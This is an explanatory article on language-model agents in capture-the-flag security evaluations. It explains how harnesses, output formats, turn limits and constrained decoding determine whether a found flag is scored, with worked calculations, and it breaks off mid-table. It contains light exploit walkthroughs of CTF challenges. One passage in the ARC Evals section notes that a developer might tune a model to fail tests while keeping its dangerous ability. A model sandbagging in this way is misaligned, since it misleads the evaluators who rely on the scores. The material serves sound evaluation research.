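# Why a language-model agent that finds a flag may fail to submit it: output formats, turn limits and structured output in security evaluations

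## How an agent earns credit for a flag

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle that hides a secret string called the flag. The player gets a program, file or server with a deliberate weakness, exploits the weakness to reach the flag, and submits the flag as proof. Hackers have competed at these puzzles since the 1990s, and teachers use them to train students. More recently, AI developers and government testers have begun giving them to agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer and reads the result, until it quits or is interrupted.

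An agent that finds a flag doesn't always submit it. It may run out of steps just after the flag appears in a command's output, write its next message in a format that the surrounding software can't read, or state the flag in a sentence without making the call that submits it. The evaluation then records a zero, just as it would for an agent that made no progress. Whether that zero is evidence about hacking ability depends on what happens between the flag's appearance and the score, most of which is routine software processing.

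### Why evaluators use these challenges

A CTF is easy to score because a program can compare the submitted string with the correct flag. No expert has to judge whether an attack worked, and flags are too hard to guess by luck. The flag's location depends on the type of puzzle. In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI described web challenges in which the flag is on a machine running vulnerable software, and cryptography challenges in which the player typically receives the flag in encrypted form. Other challenges require the player to reverse-engineer a program or find an input that exploits it while it runs.

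*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. One task, MOTP, has a login page that asks for one-time passwords. Its source files reveal the username and password (both are "admin"), and a type-checking bug lets an attacker skip the one-time passwords. The agent gets a copy of those files, but the copy contains a dummy flag. The real flag is on the server, so the agent has to carry out the attack to get it.

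Competitions also allow agents to be compared with people. The fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve the Cybench tasks. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live events, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

It is less clear how well CTFs represent real hacking. Zhang and colleagues think carefully chosen CTFs are effective proxies, but grant that each one usually tests a single skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same reservation. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025. But AISI also built separate simulated networks, because a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

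### One attempt, from prompt to score

The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It builds the prompt, reads the model's output, runs the actions, enforces limits and records the result. In an invented, very easy challenge, the harness starts an isolated Linux machine with a small folder on it and sends the model a prompt. The prompt gives the flag format, `flag{...}`, and lists two tools, `bash` for running a shell command and `submit` for handing in an answer.

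The model can't run commands itself, so it writes a line of reasoning and a request to run `ls -a`, which lists the files in a folder, including hidden ones. The harness picks out the request, checks that `bash` is a tool it offers, and passes the command to the shell. The shell prints two names, `readme.txt` and `.old_config`. The harness appends that text to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This cycle of model output and environment response is one turn.

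On the second turn, the model sends a command to display `.old_config`, and the shell prints `backup_key=ZmxhZ3t0aWRlX3RhYmxlc30=`. The string looks like base64, a common way of writing data in plain characters, so on the third turn the model sends a command to decode it. The shell prints `flag{tide_tables}`.

The model has now found the flag, but its score is still zero because the flag appears only in tool output in the transcript, the full record of the attempt. On the fourth turn, the model calls `submit` with the flag as its argument. The harness passes the string to the checker, which compares it with the stored answer and returns 1. The checker would have returned 0 if the model had dropped the final "s". An exact-match checker would also reject "The flag is flag{tide_tables}", but the sample CTF task in the guide to Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, would accept it because that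 task only checks whether the answer contains the flag.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this loop and introduces InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges with the same design. An action is "admissible" only if the environment can parse and execute it. The loop repeats until the agent issues a special submit action. The environment computes a reward, r = R(s_T, submit), only after that action, where s_T is the environment's final state and r lies between 0 and 1.

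Cybench's checker also searches the output of the agent's commands and awards the point if the flag appears there. Under that rule, the attempt above scores on turn three and doesn't need a fourth turn. Two evaluations can therefore give the same behaviour a 0 and a 1 without either having a bug.

### Getting an action out of a model

The step that sounds most trivial, "the harness picks out the request", can work in two quite different ways.

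In the older method, the harness reads the agent's action from free text. The Cybench agent of 2024 had to write every response under five headings: a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought, a log and an action. The action had to start with "Command:" or "Answer:", and a parser (code that searches text for a fixed pattern) found that label. Whatever followed "Command:" went to the shell unchanged, while "Answer:" triggered scoring and ended the task. A model that writes "the flag is flag{tide_tables}" in its thought but leaves out the "Answer:" line has submitted nothing. A format error is an output that the harness can't parse into any action, while an invalid action is one that parses but calls a tool that doesn't exist or gives a tool the wrong arguments.

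The newer way is a native tool call. Along with the prompt, the developer sends a list of tools, each with a name and a schema, a formal description of the arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that its interface inserts these definitions into the model's instructions in a syntax the model was trained on. The model's call then arrives as an object separate from its prose. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the object's fields as an identifier, the tool's name and the tool's input. For the invented challenge, the name would be `submit` and the input the flag. The harness runs the function and returns the result under the same identifier.

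Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that a developer who writes a search pattern to extract a decision from a model's text should have made that decision a tool call. It also says that Claude calls Anthropic's published tools, including a shell tool, more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because it was trained on those exact definitions. Anthropic gives no figures for the difference, but if it's real, an evaluator who writes a custom shell tool could lower an agent's score by a few points.

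An agent that uses native tool calls can still fail to submit a flag. OpenAI describes matching the schema as "best effort" unless the developer turns on strict mode, which uses structured output. Structured output usually relies on constrained decoding, where the software blocks any token that would break the schema. But a schema governs only the form of a call, and the model may not make one. AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for Inspect's standard agent, notes that models sometimes talk about calling `submit` and then don't call it. AISI attributes this to an oversight by the model, and by default Inspect replies with a message telling the model to carry on or to submit. The basic loop in Anthropic's documentation instead exits when a response ends without a tool request, so a harness that used only that loop would stop even if the agent had found the flag and not submitted it.

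### What can end an attempt early

Agents can get stuck and waste money, so evaluations set a budget. AISI's *Setting Limits* lists the caps that Inspect offers, which are not fully interchangeable: clock time, working time (which excludes, for example, waiting for a busy server), messages, turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost.

Inspect counts one call to the model as one turn, but the model's output and each tool result are separate messages. If a conversation opens with two messages and every turn adds two more, a cap of 30 messages allows 14 turns. If the model makes two tool calls per turn, each turn adds three messages and the same cap allows about nine turns.

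A token cap can end a run sooner than its size suggests, because the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn and Inspect by default counts all of it. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, turn n uses roughly n thousand, and the first n turns together use about 500 × n × (n + 1). A cap of 500,000 tokens is therefore reached at around turn 31. Inspect can also count only the tokens that the model generates. If those make up 300 of each 1,000, the same cap lasts for more than 1,600 turns.

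An evaluation may also cap the length of each response. Zhang and colleagues allowed 2,000 output tokens per response, and found that OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing under that cap. They raised it to 32,768 for that model, which would otherwise have seemed weak at hacking because of its empty responses.

The context window, the most text a model can process at once, is a limit of the model itself. When it fills up, Inspect's standard agent ends the run by default. An evaluator can instead have the harness drop about 30% of the conversation or summarise it, which keeps the agent running but may discard something it needs. The Cybench harness kept only the opening prompt and the last three responses and results, so a flag printed on turn five was no longer in the model's context by turn nine unless the model had copied it into its notes.

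When an attempt hits a limit in Inspect, the checker still runs on whatever output the model has produced, but AISI warns that the attempt is "nearly always" marked incorrect. In the invented challenge, the agent scores 0 with a cap of three turns and 1 with a cap of four, although its first three turns are identical. Evaluators can give partial credit by scoring intermediate steps. Cybench has a mode in which the agent answers questions about each stage of an attack in order, and in one run on MOTP, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, for a score of 4/5. However, the headline figures for CTFs mostly use all-or-nothing scoring.

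### Several attempts at the same task

Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often repeat each task. They usually report pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k independent attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts each of four challenges three times. It solves the first challenge all three times, the second once, and the other two never. Four of the twelve attempts succeed, so the single-attempt rate, pass@1, is 33%. Two of the four challenges are solved at least once, so pass@3 is 50%. If an agent has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.2, that chance is 49% with three attempts and 93% with twelve.

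Interpreting a published score therefore requires knowing k, the number of attempts allowed per task. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench (five tasks) with one attempt per task and 17.5% (seven tasks) with the best of three. OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each, and reported 46.0% on high-school-level challenges. AISI's figure of 73% for Mythos Preview is an average over five runs, so it is closer to pass@1. A large k also hides unsubmitted flags, because an agent that finds a flag but doesn't submit it in one attempt may submit it in another.

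Allowing several submissions within one attempt differs from allowing several attempts, because an agent that learns its answer was wrong can continue with everything it has found, whereas a new attempt starts from nothing. Inspect allows one submission by default, and its sample CTF task allows three. This setting is easy to get wrong. The changelog of AISI's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, an Inspect version of an existing benchmark, records a fix in May 2026. The code had been passing each challenge's turn limit to the agent as its number of permitted submissions. A challenge meant to stop after ten turns, for example, would instead have allowed ten submissions.

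### Whose score it is

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines an agent harness by four parts: the loop, the tools, context management, and controls such as limits and checks. Macedo distinguishes this from an evaluation harness, which grades the work afterwards, but in CTF testing one package often does both jobs, as Inspect does. All four parts are separate from the model, and any of them can determine whether an agent earns credit for a flag it has found.

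Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several harnesses, taking the best of three attempts. With the five-heading format, each model solved seven of 40 tasks. With a persistent terminal session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight and GPT-4o solved four. The counts are small, so chance could account for some of the gap, but someone who saw only the terminal results might conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice as good at hacking as GPT-4o.

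Those models are long out of date. A web page titled *Cybench* reproduces later results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, on the 35 tasks that Anthropic's infrastructure could run. With 30 attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.89 per attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00. A score of 1.00 over about a thousand attempts means the agent lost almost no flags, so the problem can almost disappear with a capable model, a suitable harness and tasks well within reach. The 0.89 is harder to interpret, because an average doesn't separate attempts that never found the flag from attempts that found it but failed to submit it.

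## Where a found flag is lost: types of failure and a worked calculation

A transcript can show whether an agent that scored zero had found the flag, which an average score cannot. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) recorded the flag's first appearance and its submission as separate events from each transcript. After the flag appears, the agent has to recognise it, write it in the required form and make a valid submission before the budget runs out. The checker then has to accept it.

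### From appearance to score

The flag in the invented challenge was easy to recognize because `flag{tide_tables}` appeared alone on a line. Suppose instead that the agent prints all the readable text in a program, and the flag is on line 1,900 of 3,000. The agent may miss it and try something else. If the harness cuts long outputs at line 500, the flag never reaches the model.

Some agents make the opposite mistake and submit strings that obviously aren't flags. In *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash submitted `gAAAAABgarbageflag` and `gAAAAABiamdone`, which match a real flag only in their opening characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 71 failed attempts at one challenge before it succeeded. If a harness allows only one submission, an agent can't try again after a wrong one.

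An agent that recognises the flag can still write it in the wrong form. If the parser looks for a line starting with "Answer:" and the model puts that label in bold, the line starts with two asterisks instead, and the harness records a format error.

A model's output can also parse correctly without submitting the flag. The model might call `submit_flag` when the tool's name is `submit`, which is an invalid action. Or it might type `submit flag{tide_tables}` into the shell, which prints "command not found". The harness logs the second attempt as an ordinary shell command, so a count of invalid actions would miss it.

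The simplest way for an agent to lose a found flag is to run out of budget, as it did under the three-turn cap in the invented challenge. Cost caps can have the same effect. Milner and colleagues, for example, count an attempt as failed once it has used more than $3 of model time.

At the last step, the checker may reject a correct flag. This could happen if the challenge generates a new flag every time it starts and the checker still has an old one. Coding benchmarks are more prone to this error because they check answers with sets of tests rather than single strings. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a search for tests that require details the task never specified. On average, the 30 best submissions to one benchmark solved 31% of the tasks with suspect tests and 88% of the others. That gap doesn't prove that the tests rejected correct fixes, since the search may partly have selected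 for hard tasks.

Some harnesses skip most of these steps. The checker in *Mako* (2026), a system that attacks web applications, looks for the flag in tool results, as Cybench's does, but never gives credit for the agent's report alone. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), where the agent repairs bugs in real software, the harness automatically submits whatever edits the agent has made if an attempt reaches its $4 cap. These automatic submissions produced 20 of GPT-4 Turbo's 286 successes and 35 of Claude 3 Opus's 241. All 55 would have scored zero under a rule that required the agent to submit.

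### What the failure labels mean

Most evaluations don't trace each flag through these steps. They record how the attempt ended. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, ran 27 models in eight environments and sorted the endings into five classes:

- **Completed:** the task ended normally, whether or not the answer was right.
- **Context limit exceeded:** the conversation outgrew the model's context window.
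- **Invalid format:** the model didn't follow the format instructions.
- **Invalid action:** the model followed the format but chose an action that wasn't valid.
- **Task limit exceeded:** the agent reached the maximum number of turns without solving the problem, or repeated itself for many turns.

The table gives the rates for five of the environments. These rates are for older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so they do not show how current agents perform.

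| Outcome (2023) | Operating system | Database | Card game | Knowledge graph | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 75.0% | 37.9% | 51.2% | 30.1% | 13.1% |
| Context limit exceeded | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Invalid format | 0.0% | 53.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Invalid action | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Task limit exceeded | 23.9% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 22.1% |

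The same 27 models broke the format in 53.3% of database runs and in none of the operating-system runs. This gap probably comes from differences between the environments, not from a general inability to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues note that the database environment checked the format strictly and allowed no second try. They also suspect that its format was close to one that some models had seen in training, so those models reverted to the familiar version. In the household environment, where each turn offers a long list of permitted actions, the models often produced actions that weren't on the list.

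A run counts as "completed" if it ends normally, whether or not the agent solved the task. Three quarters of the operating-system runs were completed, but the best model, GPT-4, solved only 42.4% of those tasks. In a CTF, a run in which the agent submits a wrong flag would also count as completed.

None of the five classes is specific to an agent that did the work and didn't hand it in. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, do name that failure. They list four common ones:

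- an incorrect final submission
- a format violation
- a context overflow
- a "failure to commit", in which the agent carries out several operations but never explicitly submits an answer

They don't report how common each type of failure is. In their logs, a failure to commit appears as `task_limit_reached`, because the agent keeps going until it runs out of turns. In AgentBench it would be classed as task limit exceeded, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. That interpretation would be wrong if the agent had found the answer by turn six but never submitted it.

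A single run can also fit several classes of failure. Suppose an agent with a cap of ten turns makes format errors on turns three and seven and reveals the flag on turn ten, leaving no turn to submit it. The log records that the run reached the task limit, but the format errors are equally a cause, because without them the flag would have appeared on turn eight, leaving two turns to submit it. If the harness replies to each error with a long message, those messages also take up space in the context window, so format errors could cause a context overflow in a longer run.

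The failure label in a log records what stopped the agent, which may not be what went wrong. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that the test agent failed mostly by exceeding its maximum number of attempts. A manual review suggested two different reasons. In some runs, interactive commands returned their output in many small pieces, and each piece used up an attempt. In others, the agent's first approach failed and it then wrote irrelevant text, including passages on the significance of CTF competitions. A better interface might fix the first problem but probably not the second, yet both have the same label in the log. The same caution applies to *CTFusion* (2026), where the most common endings were cost limits, stalled execution and giving up, and to *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), where half of 852 failed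 runs ended when the budget ran out.

### A worked calculation

A simple model shows how many flags an agent can lose through small errors and a tight turn limit. Suppose a task takes eight valid actions to reveal the flag and a ninth to submit it. The agent has ten turns, and each is valid with probability p = 0.9. An invalid turn achieves nothing but still counts towards the limit.

The flag appears if at least eight of the ten turns are valid, and the agent submits it if at least nine are. The number of valid turns follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly k valid turns out of T is

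P(k) = C(T, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(T − k),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k turns from T. For ten turns, this gives 19.4% for exactly eight valid turns, 38.7% for nine and 34.9% for ten. The flag therefore appears in 93.0% of runs, which is the sum of all three, and the agent submits it in 73.6%, the sum of the last two. The remaining 19.4% of runs reveal the flag and score zero. About a fifth of the agents that find the flag get no credit for it.

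The lost share is always the chance of exactly eight valid turns, because seven wouldn't reveal the flag and nine would submit it. This makes it easy to work out for other settings:

| Turn limit | Chance that a turn is valid | Flag appears | Agent submits it | Found but unsubmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 19.4% |
| 11 | 0.90 | 98.1% | 91.0% | 7.1% |
| 12 | 0.90 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 2.1% |
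| 10 | 0.99 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Adding two turns, which researchers have also tried on InterCode-CTF, cuts the loss from 19.4% to 2.1%. Raising validity to 0.99 cuts it to 0.4% with no extra turns. In both cases the score rises from 73.6% to over 97%, although the model finds the flag only slightly more often than before. An evaluator who saw only the scores might think that the model had become much better at hacking.

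The lost runs appear to be of two types. Each has exactly two invalid turns, and there are 45 ways to place two turns among ten. In 36 of the 45, the flag appears on turn ten and the agent has no turn left to submit it. In the other nine, the flag appears on turn eight or nine and every remaining turn is invalid. So 80% of the losses look like a turn-limit problem and 20% look like a format problem. Both have the same cause, since one fewer invalid turn would have let the agent submit the flag in any of these runs.

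A generous turn limit solves the problem for this task, but a benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, and a higher limit also lets an agent find the flag in longer tasks. With 60 turns and p = 0.9, a task that takes 54 valid actions to reveal the flag loses 16.9% of its runs in the same way. The losses are heaviest on the hardest tasks an agent can do, which often matter most to an evaluator who wants to know where a model's ability ends.

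### When one error makes the next more likely

The calculation assumes that turns are independent, but an agent's chance of producing a valid turn changes after an invalid one. SWE-agent's edit command rejects any change that would introduce certain errors, such as bad syntax, and prompts the model to try again. Yang and colleagues found that an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection.

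Together, these figures imply that about 78% of edits succeeded first time (if the share is x, then x + 0.572 × (1 − x) = 0.905). After one failure, the chance of ever succeeding was 57.2%, lower than the chance of succeeding on the first try. Streaks of failed edits that ended without a success averaged 5.6 edits. Some edits may fail repeatedly because they are harder than others, but that would also break the assumption that every turn has the same chance of being valid.

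If the chance of a valid turn stays at 0.9 after a valid turn but falls to 0.57 after an invalid one, an agent with ten turns submits the flag in 60.8% of runs rather than 73.6%. The 0.57 is a rough figure taken from the edit data, which measure something slightly different. The share of runs in which the agent finds the flag but doesn't submit it hardly changes, at 18.2%. With twelve turns, that share is 7.5% instead of 2.1%. Extra turns still help, but they help in fewer runs when the agent uses them to repeat its mistake.

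Repeated errors can distort the estimate far more than this if they affect only one kind of action. Suppose a model writes every shell command correctly but gets the `submit` call wrong every time. In a ten-turn run it makes eight valid calls and two invalid ones, so 80% of its turns are valid, but it loses every flag it finds. Extra turns would not help. This could plausibly happen because an agent may run dozens of shell commands in an attempt, each serving as an example for the next, but call `submit` only once. The opposite case is a model that gets every turn right in 90% of runs and every turn wrong in the rest. Its average validity is 0.9, but it never loses a flag it has found. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to lost flags unless the evaluator also knows how the errors are distributed across actions and runs.

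SWE-agent's rule for malformed replies is meant to stop errors from spreading. Each reply must contain one discussion and one command. If it doesn't, the harness sends an error message that repeats the required format and asks for another reply. After three malformed replies in a row, the harness ends the run and submits any edits made so far. If the model recovers, the harness deletes the malformed reply and the error message from the conversation (although the main text of the paper says the first error message stays). Yang and colleagues reason that each well-formed reply in the history acts as an example of how to write the next one. A malformed reply left in place would presumably act as a bad example.

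The format caused very little trouble. Only two of the more than 4,000 runs in the study ended because of three malformed replies. The paper has no comparison with a harness that leaves the errors in the history, so this low number may be due less to the deletion rule than to the models or the simple format.

In the ten-turn example, ending a run after three errors doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds, because an agent with three invalid turns has at most seven valid ones, too few to reveal the flag. With twelve turns, the rule would end some runs that could still have succeeded, because three errors leave up to nine valid turns, which is enough.

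### Whether a format failure is a failure of ability

An evaluator who discovers that an agent found a flag but failed to submit it has to decide how to treat the score of zero. ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, wrote guidelines for this decision that divide the causes of failure into three groups.

A spurious bottleneck can greatly affect the score but is unrelated to underlying ability. A small amount of training, a modest change to the harness or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. A "real" bottleneck, in the guidelines' term, has no obvious fix. The third group, tradeoffs, consists of failures that are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause harm on others. One example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

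Most of the ways to lose a flag fall into the first group. The guidelines list failure to follow simple formatting as spurious, along with incorrect automatic scoring, prompts that give the wrong syntax for a tool, and token limits set by mistake. A failure to recognize the flag is harder to classify. If the flag is in the model's context and the model doesn't use it, the failure would probably count as real under the guidelines, which put trouble using earlier information in that group. If the harness had removed the flag to save space, the failure would be a tradeoff, because trimming the conversation helps on other tasks.

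The evaluator should try to fix real bottlenecks on a separate set of practice tasks, then leave any that remain in place for the final test. The evaluator should always remove spurious bottlenecks, whether by correcting the problem and running the task again, patching it and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success. If the agent found the flag but botched the submission, the last option means awarding the point.

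ARC Evals give this advice because they want to know how dangerous a model could become with moderate effort. Someone who steals a model can retrain it. Users of a widely available model will try more prompts and tools than any evaluator can test in advance. A developer might adjust a model so that it fails the test but keeps most of its dangerous ability. A format error would not stop any of these people, because they could fix it in an afternoon.

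ARC Evals describe the guidelines as informed guesses and hadn't tested whether failures divide up this way. Their guess that giving up with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure looks too generous. It implies that an instruction to keep going should fix the problem. Benkraouda and colleagues tried roughly that with OpenAI's Codex model, which had given up in 98% of its failed runs. With a setting that made it persist, it solved only 15% of the 47 challenges it had abandoned. It had probably given up on the rest because it was stuck. The safest evidence that a failure is spurious is a higher score after someone has fixed it.

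A company buying an agent to test its own network may not want the corrected score, because it cares about how the product performs in ordinary use. If the agent finds a weakness and then garbles the report one time in five, the company loses a fifth of the findings it paid for. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of their benchmark. They attribute invalid formats and actions mostly to poor instruction following, which they count among the core abilities an agent needs. This skill may also matter for hacking itself, since an exploit often has to be correct to the last byte, and a model that can't keep to a simple format for ten turns might struggle with that.

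A risk evaluator and a buyer may need different scores for a model that fails under only one unusual syntax. Suppose the model solves 40 of 50 challenges with native tool calls, and 40 again in each of two common text formats. In a fourth format, which separates arguments with semicolons and doubles every quotation mark, it solves five. The risk evaluator switches to another format and reports 40, since no attacker would keep using the one that fails. The buyer also needs the score of 40 if the product uses native tool calls. If the buyer's old software accepts only the semicolon format, the buyer should use the score of five when deciding what to pay.

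So the two sides disagree less than it first seems. The buyer wants the score under one particular harness, and the risk evaluator wants the best score under any harness an attacker could easily build. Neither can use a statement that the model solves five challenges without naming the harness. The argument that following a format reveals a deeper skill also fails for this model, because it follows three formats without difficulty and still writes working exploits.

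A harder case is a model that makes errors in 5% of its turns under every format anyone has tried. There is no easy fix, so the errors are no longer spurious by the guidelines' definition. Both sides should then count them, although the risk evaluator would want to check whether a little training removes them.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran several benchmarks in one shared harness with structured tool calls. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and judging by the transcripts, fewer parsing failures seem to explain most of the gain. Llama 2 70B rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. These results are consistent with much of the 2023 failure rate being spurious, but the shared harness also changed the prompts and other settings, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

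But the same change made other scores worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 21.3% to 0.6% on the card game. On a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%, which reversed their order. After reading the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the format. A risk evaluator who takes each model's better score gets 61.2% for GPT-4o and 55.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much smaller gap than under either harness alone. A buyer who has already chosen a harness should instead compare the scores from that harness, even if that means picking the older model.

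## What structured output guarantees and what it costs

An evaluator can use structured output to restrict which tokens the model can write. This nearly guarantees that some format errors won't occur, but it covers fewer errors than the name suggests. With some models, it also lowers accuracy or stops the agent from using its tools.

### How constrained decoding works

Most schemas describe JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields between braces, as in `{"tool": "submit"}`. The software that runs the model compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can follow any partial output. After the first opening brace, for example, the grammar might allow only a quotation mark and the name of the first field.

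A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Ordinarily the software picks the next token from all of them. In constrained decoding, it first finds the tokens that the grammar allows, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. It then picks a token, adds it to the output and repeats the process. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

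P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the grammar allows token s, and P_C(s) = 0 otherwise,

where P(s) is the model's own probability for s given the text so far, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose an agent has found a flag and has written `{"tool": "`. The schema allows two tool names, `bash` and `submit`, but the model's most likely next token is `finish`, a name used by another harness.

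| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bash` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `submit` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `finish` | 0.60 | No | 0 |

Here Z is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so `bash` gets 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The constraint rules out the invalid action `finish` but doesn't replace it with `submit`, its closest equivalent. Rescaling depends only on the probabilities the allowed tokens already had, so the agent runs another shell command three times out of four. Without the constraint, the harness would usually have rejected `finish` and could have told the model the right name.

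Constrained decoding also looks only one token ahead. Suppose the grammar allows two openings, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. Without constraints, the model's continuation would always be valid after B but only 1% of the time after A. Constrained decoding still chooses A 60% of the time and then forces the unlikely valid continuation. Sampling from complete valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities would produce B 98.5% of the time (0.4 / 0.406). *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that doing this exactly is intractable, so researchers have developed approximations.

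### Weaker ways to get a readable action

The simplest alternative is to ask for JSON in the prompt, but a small formatting error can make every answer unreadable. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o grade-school maths problems with a short prompt that requested JSON. It solved 95.7% of them but scored zero because it wrapped every answer in a markdown fence, the backticks that mark text as code, which the parser couldn't read. After an automatic optimiser rewrote the prompt, 95.2% of the answers were both correct and readable. A parser that deleted the backticks would presumably have worked too, so this is a clear example of a spurious failure.

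OpenAI's *Structured outputs* explains that the company's older JSON mode ensures valid JSON but not a match with the schema. A model could write `{"action": "submit"}` when the harness expects a field called `tool`. The output would be valid JSON, but the harness couldn't use it.

Another option is to let the model write freely, check the result and ask again if it doesn't fit. This works with any model and can catch errors that no schema describes, but the retries may use up turns. Native tool calls without a strict schema fall between prompting and constraining, since a well-formed call is likely but nothing blocks a missing or misnamed argument.

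### What the providers promise

OpenAI now promises in its documentation that with structured output the model will always follow the developer's schema, with no missing required fields and no values outside a fixed list. Anthropic makes a similar guarantee in *Structured outputs* and attributes it to constrained decoding. Both companies offer the feature for the model's reply and for the arguments of its tool calls. For tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the developer adds `strict: true` to the tool's definition.

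OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reported that a new GPT-4o model with structured output followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constrained decoding, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas.

Both companies list exceptions to the guarantee. A safety refusal may not match the schema. Refusals are rare in most applications but probably more common in security evaluations, which ask the model to break into things. Output that reaches the token limit may also stop halfway through a call. Anthropic adds that a value from a fixed list can come back with the wrong capitalisation and no error message, so a harness that compares tool names exactly could reject a call that the schema was supposed to guarantee.

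Anthropic's schemas can also require a string to match a simple pattern. An evaluator could use a pattern to require that every submission start with `flag{`, continue in lower-case letters and underscores, and end with a brace. The model could not then submit "The flag is flag{tide_tables}". But if a flag contained a digit and the pattern didn't allow digits, no agent could submit it, and the challenge would look unsolvable.

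When structured output is turned on, Anthropic changes the decoding and also automatically adds instructions about the expected format to the prompt. An evaluator who compares scores with and without the feature is therefore testing both changes at once.

### A schema with two actions

A schema for the invented challenge could require exactly two fields: `tool`, which must be `bash` or `submit`, and `argument`, which can be any string. The table shows what happens to some outputs that would fail to submit the flag.

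| What the model might try to write | Result |
|---|---|
| `The flag is flag{tide_tables}` | Impossible, since the output must start with a brace |
| `{"tool": "submit_flag", "argument": "flag{tide_tables}"}` | Impossible, since the tool name isn't on the list |
| `{"tool": "submit"}` | Impossible, since `argument` is missing |
| `{"tool": "bash", "argument": "grep 'flag notes.txt"}` | Valid, but the shell never finds the closing quotation mark |
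| `{"tool": "bash", "argument": "submit flag{tide_tables}"}` | Valid, but the shell has no such command |
| `{"tool": "submit", "argument": "flag{tide_table}"}` | Valid, but the flag is wrong |
| `{"tool": "bash", "argument": "echo flag{tide_tables}"}` | Valid, but the flag goes to the screen and not to the checker |

In the last row, the most awkward for an evaluator, the model seems to be announcing its answer as it might have done in prose, but the schema only lets it do so through an action. If it keeps running shell commands until it runs out of turns, it scores zero even though every output is valid.

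This schema applies to the model's whole reply, so each turn has to contain an action. Under strict tool use, the model can still state the flag in a sentence without making a call.

In the ten-turn calculation, 19.4% of runs lost a found flag. If half of the invalid turns break the schema and the other half are shell mistakes, structured output would prevent only the schema errors. The share of valid turns would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and 7.5% of runs would still lose a found flag.

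### Valid calls and correct calls

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured the two separately on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Each model answered 40 questions in each of two categories under five random seeds, once in its usual way and once with constrained decoding.

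| Model | Valid calls, free | Valid calls, constrained | Correct calls, free | Correct calls, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

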